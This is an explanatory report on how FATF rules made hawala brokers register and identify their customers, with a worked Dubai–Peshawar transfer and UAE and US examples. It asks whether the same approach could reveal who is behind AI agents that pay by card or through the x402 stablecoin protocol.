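# Hawala registration and customer checks as a precedent for identifying who is behind AI agents that move money

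## What are hawala and AI agents that move money?

Hawala is a way of sending money through brokers who pay out on each other's word and settle their debts later. Since 2001 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has told countries to license or register these brokers and make them identify their customers. AI agents are software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through several steps, which may include payments. Could the same approach identify the people behind agents that make payments?

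Hawala operated in South Asia centuries ago, with strong links along the trade routes to the Middle East and East Africa. Its brokers are called hawaladars. Other regions use other names for much the same business, such as hundi or underground banking, and in some countries "hawala" simply means an illegal money transmitter. FATF's *The Role of Hawala and Other Similar Service Providers in ML/TF* (2013), which draws on survey answers from 33 countries, therefore uses the term "hawala and other similar service provider" (HOSSP). HOSSPs are a type of money or value transfer service (MVTS), a category that covers any business that takes in value in one place and pays out a corresponding sum in another. They differ from other MVTS providers in settling with one another through trade, through cash, and by offsetting debts over a long period.

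### One transfer, with numbers

A construction worker in Dubai wants to send $500 to his family in Peshawar. He gives a hawala broker, or hawaladar, that amount in dirhams, gets a code and phones his family with it. The hawaladar messages a counterpart in Peshawar with the amount, the code and the name of the person who will collect the money. The same day, a relative gives the code at the Peshawar shop and is paid in rupees from the second hawaladar's till. No money has crossed the border, and the Dubai hawaladar now owes the Peshawar hawaladar $500.

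Over the following weeks some people in Peshawar want to send money the other way. A trader has a supplier to pay in Dubai, and a couple supports a son who is looking for work there. Their transfers come to $300. They pay rupees to the Peshawar hawaladar, the Dubai hawaladar pays out dirhams, and the debt shrinks to $200. At the end of the month the Dubai hawaladar sends the $200, perhaps by an ordinary bank transfer. Leaving out fees and exchange margins, the books look like this:

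| After this step | Change in Dubai hawaladar's cash | Change in Peshawar hawaladar's cash | Dubai hawaladar owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker pays in and the family collects | +$500 | −$500 | $500 |
| Others send $300 from Peshawar to Dubai | +$200 | −$200 | $200 |
| The hawaladars settle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FATF calls the middle step "reverse hawala". About 80% of the countries that answered its survey said the most common process was to settle net balances rather than transfer funds for each order. The last $200 doesn't have to go through a bank either. About 68% of the countries reported settlement in value, where one hawaladar ships goods to the other or pays a bill for him. Providers can also settle debts through a network. In FATF's example, a provider in the United States owes money to one in India, whose customer wants to send money to Somalia. A Somali provider who owes money to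 the American one pays the recipient, which settles the debts among all three providers.

The only payment that crossed the border was $200 from one small business to another. It matches no customer's transfer in amount or date, and a bank employee who looked at it would see only the two hawaladars. The message about the $500 did match the worker's transfer, but FATF found that hawaladars pass on only what they need to complete the job, generally the recipient's name and a contact number, and sometimes a reference code. The Peshawar hawaladar may never learn who sent the money, so the Dubai hawaladar who took the cash may be the only one who can name the worker.

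Brokers take a considerable risk in this arrangement. A shopkeeper in Peshawar has paid out $500 of his own money on the basis of a text message, with no collateral. *Overview of Hawala activity* (Central Bank of the UAE, 2021) describes hawala as an activity based on trust, and the older networks did run along lines of family, region or tribe. FATF emphasizes reputation instead. Customers choose a hawaladar for a record of delivering, and a hawaladar who stops delivering quickly loses that reputation. The two accounts are compatible, because a broker who cheats a counterpart in a small community would presumably lose customers as well. That gives the debt some security even where no court would enforce it.

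Hawala is cheap and quick for customers. Some countries in FATF's survey reported that hawala fees were 25–50% of what banks charge, and the money often arrives within hours because no funds have to clear. In parts of Somalia and Afghanistan, there may be no other way to transfer money.

### What hawaladars write down

Hawaladars often keep records and work in the open, despite hawala's reputation as a paperless, underground system. FATF listed both ideas among its "Hawala Myths". Investigators have repeatedly found detailed ledgers, some handwritten and some on computers. A business with thin margins has to track every deposit and payout, and a hawaladar who serves criminals needs good records even more because the settlements are more complicated. Many hawaladars are well known in their neighbourhoods and advertise openly, including some without a licence. They sell plane tickets or phone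 cards from the same counter. Most regulated HOSSPs clear their remaining balances through banks, and the Central Bank of the UAE expects almost all hawaladars to seek transfers through licensed financial institutions eventually.

This correction has limits, because FATF was reporting what some of the surveyed countries had told it, and the old picture was least accurate in Western Europe and North America. FATF also found that most unregulated HOSSPs keep records in a form that law enforcement cannot easily access, and that some providers falsify them, for example by entering the identities of real customers against criminals' cash. It distinguished traditional providers with legitimate customers, hybrid providers that also carry illicit money (knowingly or not), and criminal providers that exist to serve criminals. With traditional providers, at least, someone in the chain has met the sender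 and has probably made a note of the transfer. FATF's rules for hawaladars are meant to turn that private knowledge into a verified record that an authority can obtain.

*Customer due diligence*, often called "know your customer" or KYC, means identifying a customer, verifying the identity, finding the beneficial owner and then monitoring the relationship. The *beneficial owner* is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or for whom someone makes the transaction. If the worker in Dubai was carrying the $500 for his foreman, the worker is the customer and the foreman is the beneficial owner. Monitoring is meant to catch unusual transactions. If a labourer on a modest wage starts to bring in $20,000 every week, the hawaladar should file a *suspicious transaction report* with the country's financial intelligence unit, the office that collects and analyses such reports.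 All of these duties fall on the business that handles the money, and the sender only has to answer its questions.

### Whose agent, whose principal?

An AI agent's *principal* is the person or company it acts for, and its *operator* is whoever configures and runs it. A developer who runs an AI agent on a laptop to buy data for a project is both. When a company runs a shopping AI agent for its subscribers, the company is the operator and each subscriber is a principal.

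"Agent" and "principal" mean different things in remittance law and in writing on AI agents. In remittance law, an agent is a person or shop that a money transfer firm appoints to serve customers in its name, and the principal is the firm. FATF uses the words this way when it describes German cases in which authorised agents did illegal business on the side with software from "the principal remittance service provider". In writing on AI agents, the agent is software and the principal is its user. This report calls the appointed person or shop a "payout agent", the firm "the provider", and the software always an "AI agent".

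There is no settled view of how much independence makes software an AI agent. Participants at a meeting on 16 June had no single agreed definition, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's notes, *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The examples ranged from a narrow order ("if I board a train, pay for it") to an open one ("find me the best price"). In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe AI agents broadly as systems that sense their environment, set goals and carry out multistep tasks with little human input. They divide a payment into three layers. The first turns a person's wish into a concrete plan, the second checks whether the payment may go ahead, and the third moves the money. The first layer is probabilistic, so the same instruction can lead to different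 purchases on different days. As a design principle, Davidovic and Tourpe want fixed rules to govern the other two layers, though existing systems may not all follow it.

### A payment by card

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT to find wireless headphones for less than $150. Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, gave this example when Visa announced its work with OpenAI (Ortutay and Sweet, *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*, 2026). The AI agent searches the shops and picks a pair. At this point, OpenAI can connect the search to a user account, but the shops have only had a visit from some software.

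The next step is authorisation. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, the user reviews the item and total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The AI agent never receives the card number. It pays with a token, a substitute number, and Visa ties its tokens for OpenAI to particular AI agents and uses. Users of the Visa system can also set spending caps and restrict merchants, while Visa handles fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Some newer standards add a mandate, a signed record of what the principal has authorised.

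To settle the payment, the seller submits the token through its own bank and the card network to the bank that issued the card. That bank approves the charge, pays the seller's bank and bills the user. The seller has a token and, for headphones, a delivery address. The network can match the token to a card, and the issuing bank can match the card to a customer it identified before the AI agent was involved. A payment straight from a bank account works in much the same way. The AI agent supplies the instruction, and the bank moves money from an account whose holder it has on file. In both cases an investigator can ask the bank who the customer is, though the customer may not be the person who typed the instruction.

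### A payment from a self-hosted wallet

Card systems authorise each purchase separately. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between AI agents, argue that this makes cards a poor fit for software that makes frequent small payments during one task. A fixed card fee can also exceed the price of the purchase. Developers have therefore turned to stablecoins, crypto tokens that track a currency, usually the dollar. The AI agent pays from a crypto wallet, which is essentially a secret key that signs payments and a public address that receives them. If the user holds the key, the wallet is self-hosted, and no regulated firm has to approve a payment.

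The most widely used protocol for such payments is x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It uses the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. Suppose a developer puts $20 of the stablecoin USDC into a wallet, lets an AI agent sign with the wallet's key, and asks the agent for a report on shipping prices. The payment then works as follows.

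1. The AI agent finds a data service and requests a file. The server returns code 402 with a price, perhaps a tenth of a cent.
2. The AI agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request.
3. A *facilitator*, a relay service, verifies the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee.
4. The USDC moves from one address to the other, and the server releases the file.

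No person approves the individual purchase. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, points out that this sequence has no place for a confirmation step or a review queue.

The developer knows which AI agent is spending the money, but hardly anyone else can trace the payment to the developer. The data service receives a request and a wallet address, and the facilitator receives a valid signature. The blockchain shows the facilitator as the party that submitted the transaction and the payer as an address. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, distinguish the submitter and the payer from the operator, who may control many paying and receiving wallets at once, and they stress that nothing on the blockchain marks who controls a payment. An exchange that sold the developer the USDC may well have checked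 an identity document, but x402 doesn't carry that information to the seller. Public registries let people declare that an AI agent's address is theirs, but Hodge notes that the declarations are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants don't make them.

Some developers leave the keys with a platform that runs wallets for many customers' AI agents. The platform can tell its customers apart, but an outsider can't. Ling and colleagues observe that a platform topping up a thousand customers' wallets from one treasury produces the same pattern of transfers as one person funding a thousand wallets of their own. With a self-hosted wallet, there may be no platform to tell users apart, whereas the hawaladar in Dubai had at least seen the worker in person.

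### How far such payments have spread

AI tools that buy things for consumers have had a slow start. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy and Shopify merchants inside ChatGPT. In early March 2026 Shopify's president said that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI withdrew the feature that month. It said in *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* that the first version lacked flexibility; Ortutay and Sweet mention errors and a 4% fee that merchants found too high. That September Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said people were using AI to shop but not yet to pay, as PYMNTS reported in *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (2026). OpenAI's second attempt is ChatGPT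 Wallet. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but the wallet will at first be limited to Pro subscribers in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

x402 handles a very large number of very small payments. Participants at the June roundtable heard a figure of more than 150 million transactions. By September, Hodge had counted 198.9 million across three blockchains since May 2025, worth a total of $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each. The analytics firm Chainalysis put the total on Base alone, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, above 138 million by the third quarter, with more than 87% of payments under 10 cents (Grigera Naón, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, 2026).

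The evidence on whether the traffic is growing is mixed. Chainalysis's head of research, Eric Jardine, expects exponential growth, and the firm found that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment had dropped from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. But a cumulative total rises even when traffic slows. The roundtable's notes record that x402 volumes had "materially tapered off" and that incentives may have inflated the early numbers. *Market Data Feeds*, a page from around March 2026 by the blockchain data company Dune, gives a total of about $35 million since launch. That is an average of more than $100,000 a day, but daily volume by then was only $30,000–50,000. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million payments on Base by 23 June. Their counting rules differ from Chainalysis's, but if the two totals are even roughly comparable, very few payments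 were added over the summer.

Much of the traffic was never trade. Ling and colleagues classed 21% of the payments on Base as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the funds circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets, which could be one person's scheme or a platform's internal bookkeeping. Because facilitators cover the network fees, anyone could inflate the count at almost no cost. Fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which summarises research with the data firm Artemis, puts x402 payments at $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026, after removing identifiable wash and test activity.

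Even the genuine purchases may not come from AI agents, since any scheduled script can use x402 and leaves an identical record. Hodge screened out suspicious flows, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over more than a year, looked like the work of AI agents. His test assumes that an AI agent varies what it buys, so it would miss one that pays the same service the same price every day. He estimated that AI agents were moving about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026.

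## How were hawala operators brought under registration and customer checks?

The present rules on hawala date from the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to *Hawala & Alternative Remittance Systems*, a US Treasury page from the years that followed, the attacks drew attention to how easily people could hide and move money through such networks, and many countries began to re-examine their policies. Nobody knew how much money was involved, but the Treasury estimated at least tens of billions of dollars, and Pakistani officials thought that more than $7 billion a year reached their country alone. On 31 October 2001, FATF issued eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing, the sixth of which dealt with hawala.

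FATF could move quickly because it drew on earlier work by the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, a regional partner that had been collecting cases of underground banking since 1999. The group's *Alternative Remittance Regulation Implementation Package* (2003) states that FATF "relied heavily" on this work. The group was describing its own influence, but the claim is plausible because FATF wrote its worldwide standard in only seven weeks.

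The hijackers had mostly used banks. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that their money reached the United States through wire transfers, as cash and traveller's cheques, and through cards that drew on foreign accounts. Al-Qaeda did depend on hawala elsewhere, especially after it moved in 1996 to Afghanistan, where the banks were unreliable. Special Recommendation VI therefore addressed a channel that terrorists used, though it would probably have done little to expose the 9/11 plot.

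According to the Treasury page, the recommendation had three parts. Countries should license or register everyone who transmits money or value, including through informal networks. They should hold these businesses to FATF's existing rules on identifying customers, keeping records and reporting suspicions. And they should be able to punish those who stay unregistered or ignore the rules. The mention of informal networks mattered most for hawala, because brokers could no longer argue that they weren't financial institutions.

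### Recommendation 14

In February 2012 FATF merged its special recommendations into its main list, and the hawala rule became Recommendation 14. It is still in *The FATF Recommendations* (2012), last amended in June 2026. FATF can't legislate, so each country has to write the rule into its own law. FATF and its regional partners then assess how well each country has done so.

Under Recommendation 14, countries must license or register every money or value transfer service and supervise its compliance. They must also look for brokers who operate without a license or registration, rather than wait for them to come forward, and punish them.

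A separate rule covers payout agents, such as corner shops that serve a provider's customers. A country may license or register each agent, or it may let the provider keep a current list of them. Authorities must have access to that list in every country where the provider or its agents operate. Under either option, the provider must include its agents in its anti-money-laundering programme and monitor whether they follow it. Keeping a list spares small shopkeepers the paperwork and gives the supervisor one firm to deal with, but the supervisor then depends on that firm to know its agents.

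### Customer checks, records and reports

Registration identifies the broker to the authorities, but they learn about the broker's customers only through the duties that come with registration. The most important of these is customer due diligence.

A provider has to carry out due diligence when it takes on a regular customer. For one-off customers, FATF sets a general threshold of $15,000 or €15,000, but the threshold for money transfers is lower. Each country sets its own, at no more than $1,000 or €1,000, and a provider must verify the sender's identity for one-off transfers above it. Below it, the provider still has to collect the names of the sender and the recipient and give the transfer a reference number, but it doesn't have to verify the names. If the provider suspects a crime, it has to carry out due diligence whatever the amount.

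By this standard, the construction worker who sends $500 from Dubai to Peshawar would only have to state his name. FATF deliberately allows light checks on small sums because heavier checks would drive poor customers away from registered brokers. In February 2025 it required countries to allow and encourage simplified measures where the risk is lower.

The provider must keep its customer and transaction records for at least five years. If it suspects that money comes from crime or is meant for terrorists, it must promptly report this to the financial intelligence unit, whatever the amount and even if the customer doesn't complete the transaction. It may not tell the customer about the report.

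### The travel rule

The travel rule requires a business sending a transfer to include identifying information about the payer and payee, so that the receiving business can also check the names. FATF adopted it in October 2001 as another of the eight special recommendations, and it is now Recommendation 16.

Under the version most countries have put into law, the message for a transfer above the limit has to contain the sender's name, an account or reference number, and one further detail, which may be an address, an identity number, a customer number, or a date and place of birth. It also has to include the recipient's name and account or reference number. Since providers can choose which further detail about the sender to send, a bank in one country may get a street address while another gets a customer number that means nothing outside the firm that issued it.

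FATF revised the rule in June 2025. For cross-border payments between individuals above $1,000 or €1,000, the standard information will be name, address and date of birth (FATF, 2025). The revision also specifies that a payment chain begins with the financial institution that takes the customer's instruction. For hawala, that would presumably be the shop where the worker hands over his dirhams, not the bank that later transfers $200 between the two hawaladars. Institutions will have to adopt tools against fraud and error, such as checks that the recipient's name matches the account. Card purchases of goods and services remain exempt from most of the rule, although FATF has defined them more precisely.

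None of this binds providers yet. *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule*, by the financial inclusion organisation CGAP, notes that FATF's changes usually take effect at once, but this time countries and firms have until the end of 2030. This followed two years of difficult internal discussion. FATF (2026) published draft guidance in June 2026 and asked, among other things, whether it was clear enough on digital wallets and mobile money. The consultation closed on 21 August.

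### Registration or licensing?

FATF lets each country choose between registration and licensing. Its 2003 interpretive note to Special Recommendation VI defined licensing as a requirement to obtain permission before operating, and registration as a requirement to declare the business to an authority.

Under a licensing system, an official checks a person's record and finances before he can open a transfer shop, so a fraud conviction may keep him from ever opening. Under a pure registration system, he can start work once he sends in a form, and the conviction comes to light only if a supervisor looks for it.

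Registration is cheap and may bring in small brokers who couldn't afford a licence or wouldn't trust the licensing official. But nobody has examined the businesses on the list, so the supervisor later has to visit shops, read samples of customer files and remove people who should never have been registered. Licensed businesses also need inspections, because an honest applicant can become a careless broker, but the supervisor starts with fewer businesses and knows more about each one. A country that registers brokers without inspecting them knows who they are but can't be sure that they identify their customers.

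### The United States: a federal register and a crime

The United States uses both methods. In 1994, Congress passed a law requiring money transmitting businesses to register with the Treasury. The USA PATRIOT Act extended that law's definitions to informal networks that move money outside conventional financial institutions. President Bush signed the act on 26 October 2001, five days before FATF issued its recommendation.

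A hawaladar must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, within 180 days of opening and renew every two years. A shop that only acts as a payout agent for another firm needn't register, but that firm must keep a list of such shops and update it every January. FinCEN doesn't vet the businesses that register, and it warns the public that registration is not an endorsement. The states do the vetting through licences, which nearly all of them require. They typically ask for background checks, a minimum net worth and a bond that can compensate customers.

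Under section 1960 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly runs or owns a money transmitting business without a required state licence or FinCEN registration faces up to five years in prison. The offence also covers any transmitter who moves money that he knows comes from crime or is meant to fund it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a defendant who lacked a required state licence knew he needed one. A hawaladar who counts as a money transmitter can therefore go to prison even if his customers only ever sent wages home.

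American customer checks are lighter than this penalty might suggest. Federal rules have long required transmitters to verify and pass on a sender's identity only for transfers of $3,000 or more, three times FATF's ceiling. If the construction worker sent his $500 from New York, that rule wouldn't require the broker to check his identity card, although the broker's own compliance programme might.

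### The United Arab Emirates: registration that works like a licence

The UAE permits hawala in order to bring people without bank accounts into the regulated system, according to its central bank's *Regulation and Supervision of RHP in the UAE* (RHP means registered hawala providers). The country has had simple rules for hawala brokers since 2002. The current rules are in the central bank's *Registered Hawala Providers Regulation* (2019). The bank announced mandatory registration under them in 2020, as Gulf News reported in *Central Bank of UAE introduces mandatory registration framework for Hawala providers*.

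The UAE system is closer to licensing in FATF's sense, despite its name. An applicant describes his business and his plans for it. He must be a non-citizen resident of the UAE with a reasonable education, relevant experience, and no record of bankruptcy or crimes of dishonesty. He must also guarantee all his customers' transfers. The central bank may refuse him, and a certificate lasts one year. He must run the business himself, from premises that inspectors can visit, and he can't appoint anyone else in the UAE to serve customers for him.

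The provider must also have an account at a UAE bank, deposit customers' money in it and settle through it. Banks therefore help enforce registration. Under Part III of the central bank's hawala guidance, they must inspect the original certificate before opening an account. They should accept registered providers as customers, and they must turn away unregistered ones based in the UAE and report them. A broker without a certificate will therefore struggle to keep a bank account. The central bank acknowledges that underground brokers respond by setting up new companies and moving between banks, so it tells banks to look at what an account is actually used for.

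The laws behind the UAE's hawala rules changed in 2025. A new central bank law took effect on 16 September and repealed the 2018 law under which the bank had issued the hawala regulation, according to Gibson Dunn's *UAE Central Bank Issues New Central Bank Law Consolidating Financial Sector Regulation*. The regulation remains in force because Article 183 of the new law preserves existing rules until the bank replaces them, as Chambers notes in *New CBUAE Law No. 6 of 2025*. The UAE's *Federal Decree by Law No. 10 of 2025* also replaced the 2018 money laundering law. It took effect on 14 October, and its implementing rules followed two months later, according to the consultancy Farahat & Co's *UAE Central Bank Issues Guidelines*. The central bank's guidance for hawala providers still cites the old law, so its article numbers are out of date even where the duties still apply.

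### One customer at a registered provider

When the construction worker goes to a registered provider in Dubai, the checks depend mainly on the amount. *Part II*, the Central Bank of the UAE's guidance for providers, sets out these checks. The dollar figures here are conversions.

| Customer | Amount of the transfer | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Below AED 3,500 (about $950) | Inspect the original identity document and record basic details |
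| Individual | AED 3,500 to 54,999 | Full due diligence, with a copy of the document |
| Individual | AED 55,000 (about $15,000) or more | Enhanced due diligence, including the source of the money |
| Senior public official, or individual from a high-risk country | Any | Enhanced due diligence |
| Company | Any | Enhanced due diligence, including the company's owners |

The UAE's two thresholds almost exactly match FATF's $1,000 and $15,000. Below the lower threshold, the UAE is stricter than FATF because the provider must inspect an identity document for every transfer, however small, even for a regular customer it has known for years.

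The worker's $500 is about AED 1,840, which puts him in the lowest band. He fills in a form and shows his Emirates ID, the national identity card, or a passport if he has no card. The clerk enters his name, address, mobile number, nationality, date of birth and card number in the shop's system, which prints them on the receipt. The provider must also record his occupation and the name and country of the relative in Peshawar.

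Before any money moves, the clerk checks the names of the worker, the relative and the Peshawar hawaladar against the sanctions lists of the United Nations and the UAE. If the worker shares part of a name with someone on a list, the provider suspends the transfer, reports the partial match and waits for instructions. If the match is certain, the provider freezes the money without warning the worker. It can't return the cash, and it must report the freeze within two business days.

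The worker's name isn't on a list, so the transfer goes ahead. The provider gives the transfer a unique number and sends all the customer's details to Peshawar. A code and a name would once have been enough. The provider deposits the cash in its settlement account and keeps the records for at least five years. It must also upload the details of the transfer, the sender and the recipient to the central bank the same day.

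The daily upload goes well beyond what FATF asks. In most countries, a customer's identity stays in the provider's files unless the provider becomes suspicious or an investigator asks for it. The UAE's central bank receives the name of every customer of every registered provider, so it could look for a person who sends small sums through ten different shops, a pattern that no single shop could see.

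If the worker came back the next month with AED 10,000, the provider would have to copy his identity card and ask what the transfer was for. With AED 60,000, he might have to show a pay slip, and a manager would have to approve the transfer. Splitting the money into smaller transfers wouldn't necessarily avoid these checks, because the provider should apply full due diligence if someone seems to be keeping each transfer under AED 3,500 on purpose. The provider should also compare his yearly total with his income, since $500 a week adds up to $26,000 a year, and consider filing a suspicious transaction report if he can't explain the difference. It should also consider filing one if a customer leaves after learning what information it has to collect.

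These checks are weaker against someone who sends money for another person. If the worker is carrying the $500 for his foreman, the clerk will record the worker's authentic identity card and not the foreman's identity. The basic check for small sums doesn't require the clerk to ask whose money it is. The central bank relies mainly on the provider's judgement to catch such cases, for example when the amounts don't fit the customer's job or when he seems to be acting for a business.

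If a clerk brings money on behalf of a building firm, the firm is the customer. The provider must identify the clerk, see proof that he may act for the firm, and identify every individual who owns at least 25% of it. If another company owns the firm, the provider must trace the ownership back to individuals. If nobody owns 25%, it identifies the senior manager instead. But the provider may take the owners' names from the clerk, and must ask for documents only if it doubts his answer.

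### The older meaning of "Know Your Agent"

The UAE provider also has to check its payout agent, the business in Peshawar that pays out the money. It must verify the agent's identity, find out who owns it, and learn what customers it serves and what volumes it handles. It should look into the agent's reputation, including any past investigations for money laundering, and make sure the agent has its own controls. The checks continue for as long as the two do business, and the provider has to give the central bank an up-to-date list of its payout agents and their countries.

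Compliance manuals in the remittance industry called checks on payout agents "Know Your Agent" before anyone used the phrase for software. A money transfer firm that appointed a grocery in another town as its agent wanted to know who owned the grocery and whether its staff would follow the rules. People who now propose "Know Your Agent" (KYA) checks for AI agents want to check the software's identity, its authority and the person answerable for it. In the older sense, the agent is a business with an owner and an address, and it questions customers on the provider's behalf. Firms therefore checked payout agents in addition to customers, never instead of them.

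### Countries that ban hawala

Slightly more than half of the countries that FATF surveyed for its 2013 report barred hawala and similar providers. Pakistan, where the worker's family lives, has such a ban. Under its Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1947, only dealers authorised by the State Bank may handle foreign exchange, and people can lawfully send money home through banks and licensed exchange companies. A hawaladar in Peshawar who nets off debts with Dubai outside that system commits a crime. India also reserves such transfers for authorised firms, and its Foreign Exchange Management Act of 1999 allows fines of up to three times the sum involved.

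Such laws protect a country's control over its currency, but they are a poor way to find out who is sending money. An illegal broker is unregistered and unsupervised, and he can hardly report a suspicious customer without exposing himself. The authorities have to learn about his customers from banks that notice odd patterns in his accounts, or from ledgers the police seize.

A single hawala transfer can involve two of these legal models. A registered provider in Dubai must make sure that its payout agent isn't breaking the anti-money-laundering laws that apply to the agent. On a strict reading, this would rule out an illegal hawaladar in Peshawar, although someone could argue that Pakistan's exchange controls aren't anti-money-laundering laws. The provider must also demand full customer information from foreign partners, even though UAE law doesn't bind them.

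When FATF carried out its survey, most countries let their registered transmitters work with foreign partners who had no licence or registration, which FATF thought might be a critical vulnerability. A regulator could have a complete file on the sender while an unregistered broker in another country paid the money to someone nobody had identified.

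## Did registration reveal who was sending the money?

Registration could reveal a sender only if the broker registered and then checked his customers. In the first decade, few brokers registered and few authorities monitored those that did. In 2013, twelve years after it first told countries to regulate hawala, FATF reviewed the results and concluded that supervision of these brokers had been "largely ineffective" worldwide. Its figures cover laws, registered firms and penalties rather than senders, so they are indirect evidence of whether registration revealed who was sending the money.

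### What countries told FATF in 2013

Of the 33 countries in the survey, 15 let hawaladars operate if they registered or held a licence, and 18 treated them as illegal. Eleven of the 17 developed countries allowed hawala, but only four of the 16 developing ones did. Some developing countries said they didn't allow it because they lacked the capacity to supervise it. But the number of bans is slightly misleading. Some of the 18 countries use the word "hawala" only for illegal transfers and license the same service under another name, such as "money remitter". In others, only banks and similar institutions may send money, so hawaladars are, in FATF's words, "simply supposed to be non-existent".

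Most of the other questions drew fewer answers, partly because members of the Asia/Pacific Group received a shorter questionnaire.

| Question | Countries that answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May hawaladars operate if they register or get a licence? | 33 | 15 yes, 18 no |
| Has legalising them helped to formalise the remittance market? | 10 | 8 yes |
| How many providers have registered or hold a licence? | 7 with exact numbers | 4 to 26 per country |
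| Does a separate team inspect them? | 11 | 5 yes |
| Is there a mechanism for finding unregistered operators? | 21 | 11 yes |
| Must money transmitters deal only with registered or licensed firms in the recipient's country? | 21 | 8 yes |
| Must they send the money directly to the payout country? | 16 | 3 yes |
| Can people who transmit money without permission go to prison? | 22 | 17 yes |

Eight of ten governments thought legalisation had worked, yet none of the seven that gave an exact number had more than 26 registered providers. One other country had registered more than 1,000 businesses, but its register covered every kind of informal value transfer. FATF noticed the apparent contradiction and thought it very likely that unregistered hawaladars were still operating.

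Legal remittances can rise sharply even if most brokers never register, because the number of registered brokers is a poor guide to how much money they handle. Suppose a country has 300 hawaladars and legalises the trade. The 20 largest, who together handle 40% of the money, register. Legal remittances jump, and the finance ministry can correctly report that the law helped. The other 280 brokers go on as before, and the authorities learn nothing new about their customers.

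The counts also left out payout agents, and one registered provider may have many. Some customers may have moved from a hawaladar to an ordinary remittance company, which would formalise the market without adding any hawaladars to the list. Many of the officials who judged the policy a success were presumably also running it. FATF didn't publish the volumes needed to work out how much of the money went through registered providers. If a country has 26 registered providers and an unknown number of unregistered ones, its officials can't know what share of its hawala customers anyone has identified.

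### Why FATF blamed the supervisors

The rules were mostly in place. Fourteen of the countries that allowed hawala described the duties they imposed. All 14 required providers to identify their customers and verify their identities, and 13 required them to report suspicious transactions.

All 11 countries that answered a question about penalties could punish a provider for failing to register or to check customers, but most had penalised very few in the previous five years. Most countries could also imprison people who transmitted money without permission, but FATF found that they hadn't used such penalties effectively either. Only seven countries could say how many suspicious transaction reports they had received about unregulated brokers, and their numbers ranged from about eight to about 220 a year.

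Small brokers had little reason to register, since registering brought immediate expense and paperwork while a penalty for staying out was unlikely. FATF was more concerned about the lack of supervisory resources and commitment than about the settlement methods that make hawala hard to trace. Its judgment of "largely ineffective" therefore applies to supervision, and leaves open how well customer checks would work in a country that took them seriously.

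Unregistered partners abroad left one gap. Another was that 13 of 16 countries let the money pass through a third country, so even a diligent supervisor might see only the first leg of the transfer.

Countries have passed many laws since then. FATF (2022) combined its evaluations of 120 countries, covering every sector under its standards, from banks to estate agents. By then, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the assessed countries were rated only low or moderate on how well their private firms prevented money laundering and terrorist financing, and just 10% supervised those firms effectively. FATF criticized many countries for taking a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

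Hawaladars make up a tiny part of those averages, but they are unlikely to do better than the rest, since FATF found that small financial firms generally understood their risks poorly. Countries did even worse on company ownership, where 52% had adequate laws for finding out who is behind a company or trust and 9% were substantially effective at it. So when a building firm sends money through a registered hawaladar, the hawaladar's file may well name the firm but contain nothing reliable about its owner.

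### What exposed the brokers

The best-documented success comes from Australia, where the financial intelligence unit, AUSTRAC, also supervises remittance dealers. AUSTRAC gets two sets of reports on the same money. Dealers report the large cash sums they take in and the transfers they send abroad, and their banks report the cash deposits and overseas transfers that the dealers make as customers. If a dealer is honest, the two sets of figures should roughly agree.

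According to the case study in FATF's 2013 report, AUSTRAC noticed a sharp rise in one dealer's cash business and compared his reports with the banks' reports over ten months. The dealer had reported AUD 48 million in cash deposits, while the banks had reported AUD 92 million. He had reported AUD 55 million in outgoing transfers, while the banks had reported AUD 95 million. He had also reported that most of the money went to Iran, but the banks had sent a significant part of it to the United Arab Emirates.

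The police charged the dealer and an associate with money laundering. The associate had allegedly deposited cash for third parties, openly and at the same bank branch. At their peak, the dealer's accounts took in AUD 1 million a day. The police stopped the operation and restrained AUD 1.2 million but never established where the money had come from.

This worked because the dealer could falsify his own reports but not the banks'. Registration provided one of the two sets of figures. Comparing them exposed the dealer and the man who carried the cash, but not the people whose cash it was. If a dealer settles in goods or banknotes instead of through banks, there may be no second set of figures to compare.

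In the United States, FinCEN sent banks an advisory on informal value transfer in September 2010, with recent case examples. The number of suspicious transaction reports mentioning such transfers then rose by more than 500%. The advisory had also asked banks to write "IVTS" in their reports, so some of the increase may have come from reports that banks would have filed anyway under a different description. FATF noted that nobody had determined how many of the reports actually involved hawala, and 57% of the reports referred to suspicious currency exchange.

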